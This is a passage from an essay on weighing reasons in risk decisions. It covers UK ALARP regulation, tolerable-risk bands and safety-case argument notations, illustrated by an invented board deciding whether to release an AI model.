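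Xie also questions whether people who argue this way are committed to an on-balance premise. Hansen tried to derive the commitment from the phrase "even though". He argued that anyone who says "release, even though there is a risk, because research will benefit" presents the benefit as stronger than the risk. Xie replies that "even though" connects the risk with the conclusion, not with the benefit, so Hansen can't derive that comparison from the phrase. Xie seems right about the language, but the point matters less for a board, because the people a board exposes to risk can ask it to state the comparison.

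### Objections that no benefit can outweigh

Some decisions with reasons on both sides may not need weighing. Hitchcock (2013) argues that weighing pros and cons is only one way to judge whether a conclusion follows, and that a conclusion may follow conclusively, non-conclusively or not at all. Fairclough, in *"Conductive" argumentation in the UK fracking debate*, gives an account of when weighing should begin.

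Her example is Lancashire County Council's decision in June 2015 on applications from the drilling company Cuadrilla to explore for shale gas. The council's planning officer recommended approval. He conceded that there would be traffic, noise and damage to the view, but said these effects would be temporary and conditions could minimise them. After deliberating for several days, the councillors refused the applications because they considered the effects unacceptable.

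Fairclough distinguishes counter-considerations, which benefits can outweigh, from critical objections, which override any benefit. In her view, people should look for critical objections first. If they find one, they can deduce that they should reject the proposal, because it has an unacceptable consequence. They should weigh costs and benefits only if they find none. She concludes that there can be conclusive arguments against a proposal but never for one, since new information can always defeat an argument in favour.

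New information can also defeat an argument against a proposal, for instance if engineers find a way to prevent the damage. The asymmetry is more convincing as a claim about values, because one unacceptable feature can be enough to reject a proposal, while one good feature is rarely enough to approve it. The board's value principle has this form because it only prohibits.

Fairclough accepts that people may disagree about whether an objection is critical or only a counter-consideration. The planning officer and the councillors disagreed about this, so somebody still has to judge which objections are critical. She also allows for weighing when every option has unacceptable consequences and people have to choose the least bad.

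### Reasons that change with context

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy challenged the idea that anyone could list the relevant reasons in advance. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defended holism about reasons, the view that a consideration may count in favour of something in one case and count against it, or not at all, in another. For example, if something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, a model's clear explanations of laboratory methods may count in favour of deploying it to vetted biologists and against deploying it to anonymous users.

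Dancy's view is more radical than Ross's. Ross thought that a promise always counts for something, even when another duty outweighs it, whereas Dancy thought that its force could disappear altogether. If Dancy was right, we can't safely assume that a given feature always counts in favour of release, even if that seems plausible.

Defenders of rules can reply that the exceptions belong in the rule. "Clear explanations of laboratory methods count in favour of release if the developer vets its users, and against it otherwise" is a general principle, and it is consistent with everything Dancy would say about the example. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have similarly argued that holism is compatible with general principles. Brun and Betz suggest a similar treatment for conflicts within a single rule. Someone who has to lie either to a stranger or to her grandmother can replace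 "you must not lie" with separate rules about strangers and relatives. She still has to balance the two rules against each other, but she can now see what the choice is.

A board can write into a rule only the exceptions that somebody has thought of. It could add "unless the circumstances are abnormal", but the directors would then have to judge whether they were. It may be better to apply the rule to the cases it was written for and return the others to the board. A developer needs rules for a few kinds of system and a few kinds of use, which is a much smaller task than writing rules for all of morality.

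### Options without a common scale

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz raised a different problem in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Such options can be recognized because a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other. Someone torn between careers in law and music may still be torn after a law firm slightly raises its salary offer. If the careers had been exactly equal in value, the extra money would have made law the better choice.

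A director who finds release and withholding hard to compare might reasonably say that a 1% gain in benefits doesn't help her decide. Expected utility doesn't allow for this. With the midpoint estimate of the risk, increasing the benefit of release from 10 to 10.1 was enough to change the verdict from withholding to release.

Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options can still be comparable. She called them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, ending with Michelangelo. One small step seems unlikely to make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. If neither is more creative, and a small improvement to one wouldn't change this,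 they are not equal and must be on a par. A sceptic can answer that we may simply not know who is more creative, or that "more creative" is too vague to give an answer. The same doubts apply to the director's hesitation.

Kock also insists that incommensurable reasons can be compared, since people compare them whenever they make a difficult choice. He contrasts them with the side and diagonal of a square, which have no whole-number ratio but are both lengths, so anyone can show that the diagonal is longer. The removal of a dictator and the lives lost in a war share no such dimension. Kock concludes that each person's comparison is legitimately subjective and that we shouldn't expect debate to produce agreement. He asks debaters to acknowledge the good arguments on the other side and explain why they find their own stronger. A board could meet that standard, but it would still be imposing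 its subjective comparison on people who had no part in the debate.

A decision rule can give an answer even if the options lack a common scale. The board can check a risk estimate against a ceiling without measuring lives against research, and it can adopt a rule of withholding the model whenever the options are on a par. But it can't defend these rules by claiming they always select the better option.

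### Protection against bias and pressure

Another defence of rules is that they restrain the people who decide. By the time the directors weigh the reasons, investors may have committed money and a competitor may have announced a launch date. The benefits of release may seem weightier than they did a year earlier. Since nobody can measure the weight of a reason, neither the directors nor their critics can easily tell whether new evidence or pressure caused the change. If the directors have published a risk ceiling before testing begins, they have to meet it, break it or change it openly.

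Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that rules give the wrong result in some cases because they generalise, but that following them can still be sensible if we don't trust decision-makers to identify those cases correctly. A developer following a rule could therefore hold back a harmless model. A rule that required release below the ceiling could also force the board to release a model that the directors had good reason to fear. A rule that only forbids release above the ceiling avoids this second problem and still protects against commercial pressure, which usually favours release.

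### A panel of three reviewers

So far the directors have acted as one decision-maker. Suppose instead that the board appoints three reviewers, who each agree to support release if and only if they accept two premises. The evidence premise is that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million. The value premise is that a risk below that level is acceptable. Reviewer A accepts both. B accepts the evidence premise but thinks one in ten million is too high a limit. C accepts that limit but thinks the tests were too weak to support the estimate.

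| Reviewer | Accepts the evidence premise | Accepts the value premise | Supports release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority opinions are inconsistent even though each reviewer is consistent. The panel accepts each premise by two votes to one and rejects the conclusion by the same margin, yet all three reviewers agree that the conclusion follows from the premises. Legal scholars had already noticed that panels of judges can face the same problem.

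Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns groups that must judge at least two separate propositions and a compound of them, such as "both premises hold". No procedure can always give such a group a complete and consistent set of judgements while meeting three conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgements.
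- It gives every member's judgements the same influence.
- It settles each proposition solely by members' judgements on that proposition, using the same method for all of them.

Without the last condition, the panel can vote on some propositions and deduce the rest. It must recommend release if it votes on the premises, but must recommend against release if it votes only on the decision.

The two methods also produce errors at different rates. Suppose that each premise has a correct answer and that each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of finding it. A majority of three is right about each premise 89.6% of the time. When both premises are true, voting on the premises leads to release about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting on the decision. When the evidence premise is false and the value premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly leads to release about 9.3% of the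 time, compared with 6.9% for voting on the decision. A panel that fears a wrongful release more than a needless delay therefore has a reason to vote on the decision. The calculation is less persuasive if, as Kock believes, value premises have no answer that is correct for everyone.

Voting on the premises lets the panel publish a valid argument for its recommendation and apply the same premises to the next model. If the reviewers vote on the decision, B and C can block the release, but the panel has no shared reason that it can publish, because a majority accepts each premise that B or C rejects. A panel whose members simply weigh the reasons has to vote on the decision, since it has no agreed premises to vote on.

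Voting on premises can also be manipulated. C could block the release by pretending to reject the ceiling, which would turn the majority against the value premise. Requiring more than two-thirds support for every collective judgement would prevent the inconsistency. Fewer than a third of the members would then reject each accepted judgement, so if the panel accepted both premises and rejected release, at least one member would have to hold all three positions, which the agreed rule forbids. But a panel of three would have to be unanimous to meet this threshold. Because its members disagree on both premises and on release, the panel would reach no judgement on any of them, and the board would need a default rule for what to do next.

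Brun and Betz point out that people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about the arguments for it, and that factual disputes are sometimes easier to settle than disputes about basic values. B and C agree that the developer should not release the model yet, but only C's objection concerns the tests. If better tests convinced C, two of the three reviewers would support release and both voting methods would give the same result, although B would still think the ceiling was too high.

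## How regulators came to state acceptable risk, 1949 to 2001

The three reviewers disagreed partly because each could choose the maximum acceptable risk. Between 1949 and 2001, British courts and regulators took much of that choice away from industrial operators by stating roughly how much risk was acceptable and requiring operators to argue that they had stayed within that limit.

### A roof fall and the burden of proof

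A miner named Edwards died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) summarises the Coal Mines Act 1911 as giving mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. An owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. The burden of proof was therefore on the Board rather than the widow.

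In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained that such a proof requires the owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner need not make the sacrifice if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The widow won because the Board had not shown that it was.

Asquith weighed risk against cost on a pair of scales, a picture of practical reasoning that Wellman later rejected. Asquith deliberately tilted the scales towards safety, so an owner has to act even when the costs equal the benefit or are somewhat higher. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" to employers in general. Regulators now describe a risk that satisfies the test as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable".

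### Who makes the case and who accepts it

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, in the north-west of England, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority made plutonium for weapons. Radioactive iodine settled on farmland, and officials had milk from about 500 square kilometres poured away. The Authority both ran the reactor and judged its safety. Parliament responded with an Act in 1959 that required everyone except the Authority to get a licence from a minister before building or running a reactor. A new inspectorate assessed the applicants' safety reports and advised the minister.

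*Safety Cases* (2020) traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, though researchers worked out the concepts behind them only in the 1990s. Today, site licences require British nuclear operators to produce safety cases, which inspectors assess before the regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), permits important steps such as starting a reactor. ONR expects a safety case to give "a clear and comprehensive argument" that the operator can run the facility safely, according to guidance quoted in the slides *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation*.

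Offshore oil was regulated differently until 1988. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the old system as a rigid set of rules that applied equally to every installation and was enforced by inspectors. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably restarted a pump without knowing that other workers had removed a safety valve connected to it. Rules about equipment do little to reveal such failures of communication between shifts. Cullen also found the government's inspections of the platform superficial.

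Cullen reported in November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. The energy secretary told the House of Commons that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case (Hansard, 1990). Operators of existing installations were to submit theirs as soon as practicable, and to audit regularly whether their staff followed the safety management system. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of workplace safety, took over responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

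The new regulations, made in November 1992, took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE. They required the operator to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks, and demonstrate that it had reduced them to the lowest level reasonably practicable. Operators therefore had to show in writing, before any accident, that they met Asquith's test, which had previously been a defence to raise in court afterwards. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that companies submitted 214 of the 215 safety cases on time and the other a day late. HSE then had until November 1995 to decide which to accept. Acceptance allowed the installation to operate, but the operator remained responsible for its safety.

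### Limits, comparisons and reasonable practicability

A regulator needs an acceptability criterion to accept or reject a safety case. The criterion can be an absolute limit, like the ceiling in the invented release decision. It can also be ALARP, which depends on what further precautions would cost. Under ALARP, two plants with the same risk can receive different verdicts if one could halve its risk cheaply and the other could not.

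A comparative criterion requires a new system to be at least as safe as an existing one. French railway engineers use one called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), which a European railway standard of 1999 lists beside ALARP. The word "overall" allows a new signalling system to be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another. A comparison avoids the need to agree on how many deaths are tolerable, but it accepts whatever risk people tolerated before. It is also of little use for the first system of its kind.

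Absolute limits on risk often rest on comparisons. The aviation authorities' guidance on aircraft systems sets a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour on the probability of any failure that would destroy an airliner. In the past, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused around 10% of these, or one per ten million hours. Dividing this rate by 100 gives the limit for each failure, on the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this severity. The limit follows from these figures and a more important premise, that new aircraft should be no worse than old ones.

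HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) discusses a similar set of criteria and objects to using any of them alone. Limits that protect everyone equally can lead officials to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing only costs and benefits sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a pharmaceutical factory. HSE therefore combined the criteria, with an upper limit on risk, cost comparisons below that limit, and good practice as the starting point throughout.

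Good practice means precautions that the law, official guidance or an industry already recognises as adequate. HSE expects operators to adopt them whatever the risk estimate, on the assumption that whoever established the practice balanced cost and risk correctly. Most operators therefore never calculate anything, but they do need to know which practice is relevant. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), commissioned by the prime minister, describes how some inspectors judged the fuel-handling arrangements of a Japanese-American reactor design by a 30 cm limit on lifting fuel. The limit came from Sizewell B, the newest British plant, which had a fundamentally different design. One proposed remedy was a ramp 230 metres long. After much time and expense, the regulator accepted the original design.

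### The bands of 2001

HSE first published figures for tolerable risk in 1988, for nuclear power stations, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into Sizewell B. According to HSE, some people thought that discussing tolerable risk would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother the public. HSE disagreed, and in 2001 it extended the framework to work hazards in general.

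The framework has three bands. Above an upper boundary, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are "exceptional reasons". Below a lower boundary, it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, it is tolerable provided it is ALARP. HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that society is willing to live with the risk for the sake of some benefit, not that everyone exposed would agree to it.

| Boundary | Yearly chance of death, workers | Yearly chance of death, public |
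|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable / tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable / broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE also proposed that, for a single major industrial site, an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on a decision about one place, the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

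HSE called the figures guidelines, "not intended to be rigid benchmarks". It also admitted that the upper limits rarely make a difference. Even in mining and quarrying, the yearly death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 14,600, far below the limit for workers. The public's risk of dying in a gas accident was only about 1 in 1.5 million, inside the broadly acceptable band, yet HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were endangering tenants, often young people, by avoiding the cost of simple safety checks.

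Even when a risk falls in the lowest band, the operator must by law take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable, though HSE would not usually ask for more. The board in the invented release decision treated staying under its ceiling as enough for permission. A British operator making the same argument would leave out a premise about the precautions still available.

### A worked ALARP decision

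Suppose that 100 people work on an invented oil platform, each with a yearly chance of 3 in 10,000 of dying in an accident there. The risk is within the tolerable band, so the operator must check whether it is ALARP. A new fire barrier would cut it to 1 in 10,000 for the platform's remaining 25 years. The barrier would cost £5 million, and the operator values preventing one death at £2 million. Leaving out any discount for later years, the calculation runs:

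- **Expected deaths averted:** 100 × 0.0002 × 25 = 0.5
- **Benefit:** 0.5 × £2 million = £1 million
- **Ratio of cost to benefit:** £5 million / £1 million = 5

To apply Asquith's test, the operator needs a disproportion factor, which is the multiple of the benefit that the cost must exceed before the operator can refuse the measure. With a factor of 3, the operator must spend up to £3 million for this £1 million benefit. The barrier costs more than that, so the law does not require it. A factor of 10 raises the limit to £10 million, and the operator must then install the barrier.

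No statute sets the factor. In its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers and, for the public, from 2 where the risk is low to 10 where it is high. In 2001 HSE gave no number and wrote that the size of the bias towards safety must be argued in the light of all the circumstances. Fingleton reports that in nuclear practice the factor is 10 at the upper boundary of the tolerable band and 1 at the lower.

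Even if the operator adopts those two values, it still has to decide how the factor changes between them. If the factor rises in a straight line with the risk, a yearly chance of 3 in 10,000 gives a factor of about 3.7, and the operator can refuse the barrier. If the factor rises by equal amounts each time the risk is multiplied by ten, which is how engineers usually plot such risks, it is about 8.4, and the operator must install the barrier. Both methods fit everything Fingleton reports.

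The result depends just as much on the value given to preventing a death. HSE's benchmark in 2001 was about £1 million, which it explained by saying that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce a risk of death by one in 100,000. It used twice that figure for deaths from cancer. At £1 million a death, the barrier would cost ten times its benefit, exactly at the limit set by the higher factor.

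An operator who knows the factor, the value of a prevented death and the effect of the barrier can deduce whether it must install the barrier. Without an agreed factor, the answer depends on a judgement about what counts as "gross". HSE held that a cost-benefit analysis informs its decisions about new rules but does not determine them, since political considerations and fairness may also count.

### Whether the bands still apply

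The general bands were still in place in early October 2026. HSE has kept the framework, though it has withdrawn its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which explained how to apply the approach at major chemical sites. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation*, published in March 2026, ministers called the framework well respected and said they were not reviewing it. They complained about how the nuclear sector uses it.

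ONR derived one of its radiation targets from the lower boundary, a yearly risk of death of one in a million. The standard model of radiation harm assumes that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of death, however small the dose. The boundary therefore corresponds to a yearly dose of 0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts. Below this level, inspectors need not usually press for improvements. Fingleton objects that operators and inspectors treat the figure as a target they have to reach, at great cost and for no meaningful gain in health. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise more broadly how industry uses HSE's figures.

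The deduction is valid, but its premises give odd results when applied to ordinary radiation exposure. People in Britain receive an average of 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. Under the same model, that dose carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,700, which is above HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public. Fingleton notes that the international body responsible for the model cautions against using it to count deaths from very low doses.

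The government promised an expert panel that would define "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" for nuclear use by June 2026. By the end of September, some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late, according to a Centre for British Progress assessment reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). ONR has meanwhile consulted on new safety assessment principles, and the final version is expected in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, nuclear-news, 2026).

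Gross disproportion is less secure. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on a law that requires only what is reasonably practicable, and lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. Fingleton recommended replacing gross disproportion with a proportionality test based on the hazard, its likelihood and scale, the cost, official guidance, and whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) expects this recommendation to matter well beyond the nuclear industry. The government has instead promised to define gross disproportion in legislation, and hoped to finish by the end of 2026. Operators could deduce more of their decisions if Parliament set a number than if they used Fingleton's list, which has no weights and would leave them to weigh the factors themselves.

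### Separating assessment from management

In the early 1980s, critics accused US federal agencies of adjusting their estimates of cancer risk to suit the policies they favoured. Congress asked for a study, and the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983. It distinguished risk assessment, which establishes how likely and how serious a harm is, from risk management, which chooses what to do about it.

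Assessment has four steps in this scheme. Scientists ask whether a substance causes a particular harm, estimate how the harm varies with the dose, estimate how much of the substance people encounter, and combine these results into a description of the risk and its uncertainties. Managers then consider that description alongside costs, technical possibilities and public concerns. In the invented release decision, the analysts do the assessment and the directors are the managers.

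The council accepted that assessment involves policy. Where evidence is lacking, an assessor has to choose an assumption, for instance about whether a chemical that causes tumours in rats at high doses also harms people at low ones. Such choices carry inductive risk. The council recommended that agencies write guidelines for these choices in advance, so that nobody could pick an assumption to reach a convenient result in one case. It also rejected proposals to put assessors and managers in separate organisations, because assessors need to hear from managers what the managers have to decide.

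The council's earlier scheme had treated the final description of a risk as a summary that experts write after finishing their analysis. A technically excellent summary can still be useless if the experts studied the wrong question. People living beside a waste incinerator may want to know about their children's asthma, or whether the town needs an incinerator at all, while the analysts have estimated adult cancer deaths. *Understanding Risk*, the council's 1996 report, therefore recommended that officials involve affected people from the start, in framing the problem and choosing which harms and options to study, and that analysis and deliberation alternate.

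The council still insisted on sound science, and residents who help choose the question have no say over what the measurements show. But this revision undermines the idea that a finding is complete before anyone applies values to it. HSE reached a similar view in 2001, when it wrote that assessment and management are often very difficult to separate because officials at any stage of a decision may have to return to an earlier one.

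### Accepting options, not risks

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues questioned whether a level of risk can be acceptable in itself. They argued that people accept options, and each option brings a risk along with its costs and benefits. A patient with a fatal disease may reasonably choose an operation that kills one patient in 20. She could feel the same way about that risk and still refuse the operation for a sore knee, or for the fatal disease once a safe drug became available.

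Their book examined three ways of deciding what is safe enough: professional judgement, comparison with risks people have tolerated before, and formal analysis such as cost-benefit calculation. They concluded that none was adequate alone. Each depends on somebody's choice of which options to consider, so how the problem is defined can determine the answer.

A fixed limit is vulnerable to this argument in two ways. Suppose an old heating plant exposes its neighbours to a yearly chance of death of 2 in 10,000, twice HSE's limit for the public, and closing it in winter would expose them to a chance of 5 in 10,000 from cold. Under the limit, the plant must close, although the only alternative is worse. Now suppose the operator could build either of two new plants at the same price, with risks of 5 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000. Both satisfy the limit, but there is no good reason to build the riskier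 one.

ALARP deals with the second case by requiring the operator to compare precautions. HSE dealt with the first by allowing exceptions, such as for emergency crews who briefly run intolerable risks to save lives. HSE's limits also vary with the options available. For most new housing near a chemical plant, it advises councils to refuse permission if the yearly chance of death is above 1 in 100,000, a tenth of its general limit for the public. HSE explains that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little, while making an existing site safer can be expensive. Similarly, it said it derived the upper limits from the activities that are hardest to control.

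This is good evidence for the view of Fischhoff and his colleagues, because the regulator that published the limits set them by looking at what people could do about the risks. A limit can still be worth having. The neighbours of a plant usually don't choose among the options, and a calculation of total costs and benefits might leave a few of them with a very high risk so that everyone else can have cheaper electricity. If the limit is published, they can hold the operator to it. A published limit also protects the decision from commercial pressure, as Schauer's defence of rules would suggest.

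So the limit remains a rule that somebody adopted with a typical range of options in mind. If a plant's risk exceeds the limit and no exception applies, it follows that the operator may not run the plant. But meeting the limit isn't enough to show that the operator may run a plant, because a safer option might cost little more. HSE did not list the "exceptional reasons" that would justify exceeding the limit, so an operator who claims to have one and the regulator who considers the claim have to weigh that reason against the danger.

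## How a safety argument is built and when it is valid, 1958 to 2020

After publishing a limit on risk, a regulator still has to judge whether an operator's argument shows that a plant stays within it. British nuclear operators used to write that argument as a narrative about the plant's design. According to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, this style became inadequate in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design that used computers for functions such as emergency shutdown. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to include an explicit argument for why the evidence met the safety goals. When Wilson, Kelly and McDermid studied industrial safety cases in the 1990s, they often found a convincing argument, but they still had to annotate and cross-reference the text themselves to find it.

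Some engineers who tried to make these arguments easier to see borrowed from a philosophy book, Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958).

### Toulmin's model

Toulmin thought that logicians paid too much attention to certainty, since people in ordinary life mostly argue for conclusions that are only probable. In one of his examples, scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. Toulmin's model divides such an argument into six parts:

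- **Claim:** Peterson is not a Roman Catholic.
- **Grounds** (the facts that support the claim): Peterson is a Swede.
- **Warrant** (the rule that connects the grounds to the claim): hardly any Swede is a Roman Catholic.
- **Backing** (support for the warrant): for example, figures on religion in Sweden.
- **Qualifier** (the strength of the claim): "almost certainly".
- **Rebuttal** (circumstances in which the warrant fails): for example, Peterson grew up in a Polish Catholic family.

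The argument isn't valid, because Peterson could be one of the few Catholic Swedes. Someone using Toulmin's model would record that weakness in the qualifier and the rebuttal, and would not count it as a failure of reasoning.

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, regrets Toulmin's influence on safety engineering. Logic lets us check whether a conclusion follows without knowing what the premises are about, and he objects that Toulmin gave this up. He allows that Toulmin's approach may suit ethics, where people may not agree on any premises, but thinks disputes about safety are different. This concession seems unnecessary. Brun and Betz reconstruct ethical disputes as valid arguments to find the premises on which people disagree, and a board deciding on a release may disagree about values as well as evidence.

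It is also unclear whether the model helps people judge arguments. Rushby reports an experiment by Adelman and colleagues in which people used it to assess the arguments in two made-up magazine articles, with inconclusive results.

### One small case in two notations

In the 1990s Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), while Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and their colleagues at Adelard, a London consultancy, developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Both groups acknowledged Toulmin's influence. In both notations, engineers draw the argument as a diagram of linked shapes, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

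| Toulmin | GSN | CAE | Example from the invented release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | The model is safe enough to release |
| Warrant | Strategy | Argument | Add up the risks from every route to a catastrophe |
| Grounds | Solution | Evidence | None of 1,000 attempts got past the safeguards |

In practice, neither notation includes Toulmin's qualifier, so a reader often can't tell whether a step guarantees its conclusion or only supports it. Rushby thinks engineers should label each step as one or the other.

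A case for the invented release might contain the following parts. The figures are as invented as the rest of the example.

- **Top-level claim:** the model is safe enough to release to anyone with an account.
- **Context:** the release covers the current version of the model, with its current safeguards, for one year.
- **Definition:** "safe enough" means that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths during the year is less than one in ten million.
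- **Attackers claim:** at most 40 people would seriously try to get the model's help with a biological weapon. The evidence is the record of misuse of earlier models.
- **Safeguards claim:** each of them would have a chance of less than 1 in 500 of getting that help. The evidence is the 1,000 failed attempts.
- **Capability claim:** anyone who got the help would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing such an event. The evidence is biologists' judgement of the skill and equipment that person would still need.
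- **Other-routes claim:** the combined chance of the model causing such an event in any other way is at most 2 in 100 million. The evidence is a systematic search for hazards.

Readers can misunderstand even a case this small. Patrick Graydon, whose work Rushby discusses, found that engineers interpret the context boxes in GSN diagrams in at least three ways. One reader might take "with its current safeguards" as a promise that the safeguards will stay in place all year. Another might take it as a description of what the developer tested, with no claim that the safeguards will stay.

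GSN also lets engineers link a goal directly to its sub-goals without stating a strategy. Rushby warns that each reader may then supply a different strategy. For instance, if the developer left out the instruction to add up the risks, a reader might compare each risk separately with the ceiling, and a model with five risks that are each just under the ceiling would pass.

### Reasoning steps and evidential steps

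Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, separates two kinds of doubt, one about whether a conclusion follows and the other about what we know of the system and its surroundings. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, turns this distinction into a method for reading a case. A reasoning step derives a claim from other claims, and we can use logic to check whether it is valid. An evidential step supports a claim with evidence, which somebody has to weigh. Where a step mixes claims with evidence, an engineer can separate them by adding a sub-claim that states what the evidence establishes.

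The main reasoning step in the invented case is a calculation:

- **Biological weapons:** 40 × 1/500 × 1/1,000,000 = 8 in 100 million
- **All routes:** 8 in 100 million + 2 in 100 million = 1 in ten million

Under the safeguards claim, each attacker has a *less than* 1 in 500 chance of success, so the total is below one in ten million. (Adding the attackers' chances may overstate the risk slightly, since two could succeed in the same year, but can't understate it.) Given the definition of "safe enough", the top-level claim must be true if the four lower claims are true, and a reader can check this without knowing any biology.

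Rushby would like computers to do such checks, and quotes Leibniz's hope that people in a dispute would one day say "Let us calculate". People are not very good at checking arguments themselves. When Greenwell and colleagues examined three published safety cases, they found fallacies in all of them, and different reviewers found different ones. But automatic checking removes doubts only about the logic. For example, Rushby has used a computer to check a proof that God exists, and he remarks that most readers will respond by looking hard at its premises.

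The premises here are the attackers, safeguards, capability and other-routes claims, and each depends on an evidential step. The 1,000 failed attempts support the safeguards claim but don't guarantee it, and more evidence could strengthen that support. On Rushby's account, assessors weigh all the evidence for a claim together. If the evidence passes a threshold, they treat the claim as a "settled fact" in the reasoning steps.

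Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, add that assessors should ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. If each attacker makes 300 attempts, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, an attacker's overall chance is about 0.15%. The safeguards claim is then true, and the testers would see 1,000 failed attempts in a row 99.5% of the time. If each attempt instead has a 1 in 2,000 chance, the overall chance is about 14% and the claim is badly wrong, but the testers would still see 1,000 failed attempts in a row 61% of the time.

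The philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed measuring the weight of evidence by dividing the difference between these two probabilities by their sum. Here that gives (0.995 − 0.607) / (0.995 + 0.607), or about 0.24. A score of 1 means the evidence could occur only if the claim were true, and 0 means it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If the testers made 10,000 attempts and every attempt failed, the score would be about 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby usually advise assessors to judge this weight as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of calculating it.

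Different kinds of evidence can strengthen each other. Rushby gives an example, with probabilities he admits he "plucked from the air", in which testers check software against its specification. Faulty software passes the tests 33% of the time. If the assessors also require evidence that the specification is testable, this falls to 13%, and the Kemeny-Oppenheim score rises from 0.49 to 0.76. In the invented release, a review of how the testers graded vague answers could serve the same purpose, because a tester who misses a partial success will report a failure.

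### Side-claims, defeaters and when to stop

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote *Assurance 2.0* partly in response to systems that rely on machine learning, whose developers often think safety work slows innovation. They proposed making safety arguments more rigorous, with deductive reasoning steps wherever possible.

A step often needs a side-claim to be valid. In their example, engineers argue that a test procedure is sound because the method of judging the results is sound, the procedure itself is sound, and the software they tested is the software in use. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could go wrong, so the engineers have to add that as a side-claim and give evidence for it. In the invented case, the other-routes claim is the side-claim. Without it, the developer would have shown only that one route to a catastrophe is unlikely.

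People who build a case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask them to search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, and to record what they find. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a father who has to decide whether a student called Tim may drive his son to a football game. The case that Tim is a safe driver includes the claim that he has never had an accident. If one of Tim's references mentions a minor crash that the authorities never recorded, that is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. If Tim got his licence in a different state from the one where he will be driving, that is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the licence as evidence that he can drive safely there without suggesting that he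 drives badly.

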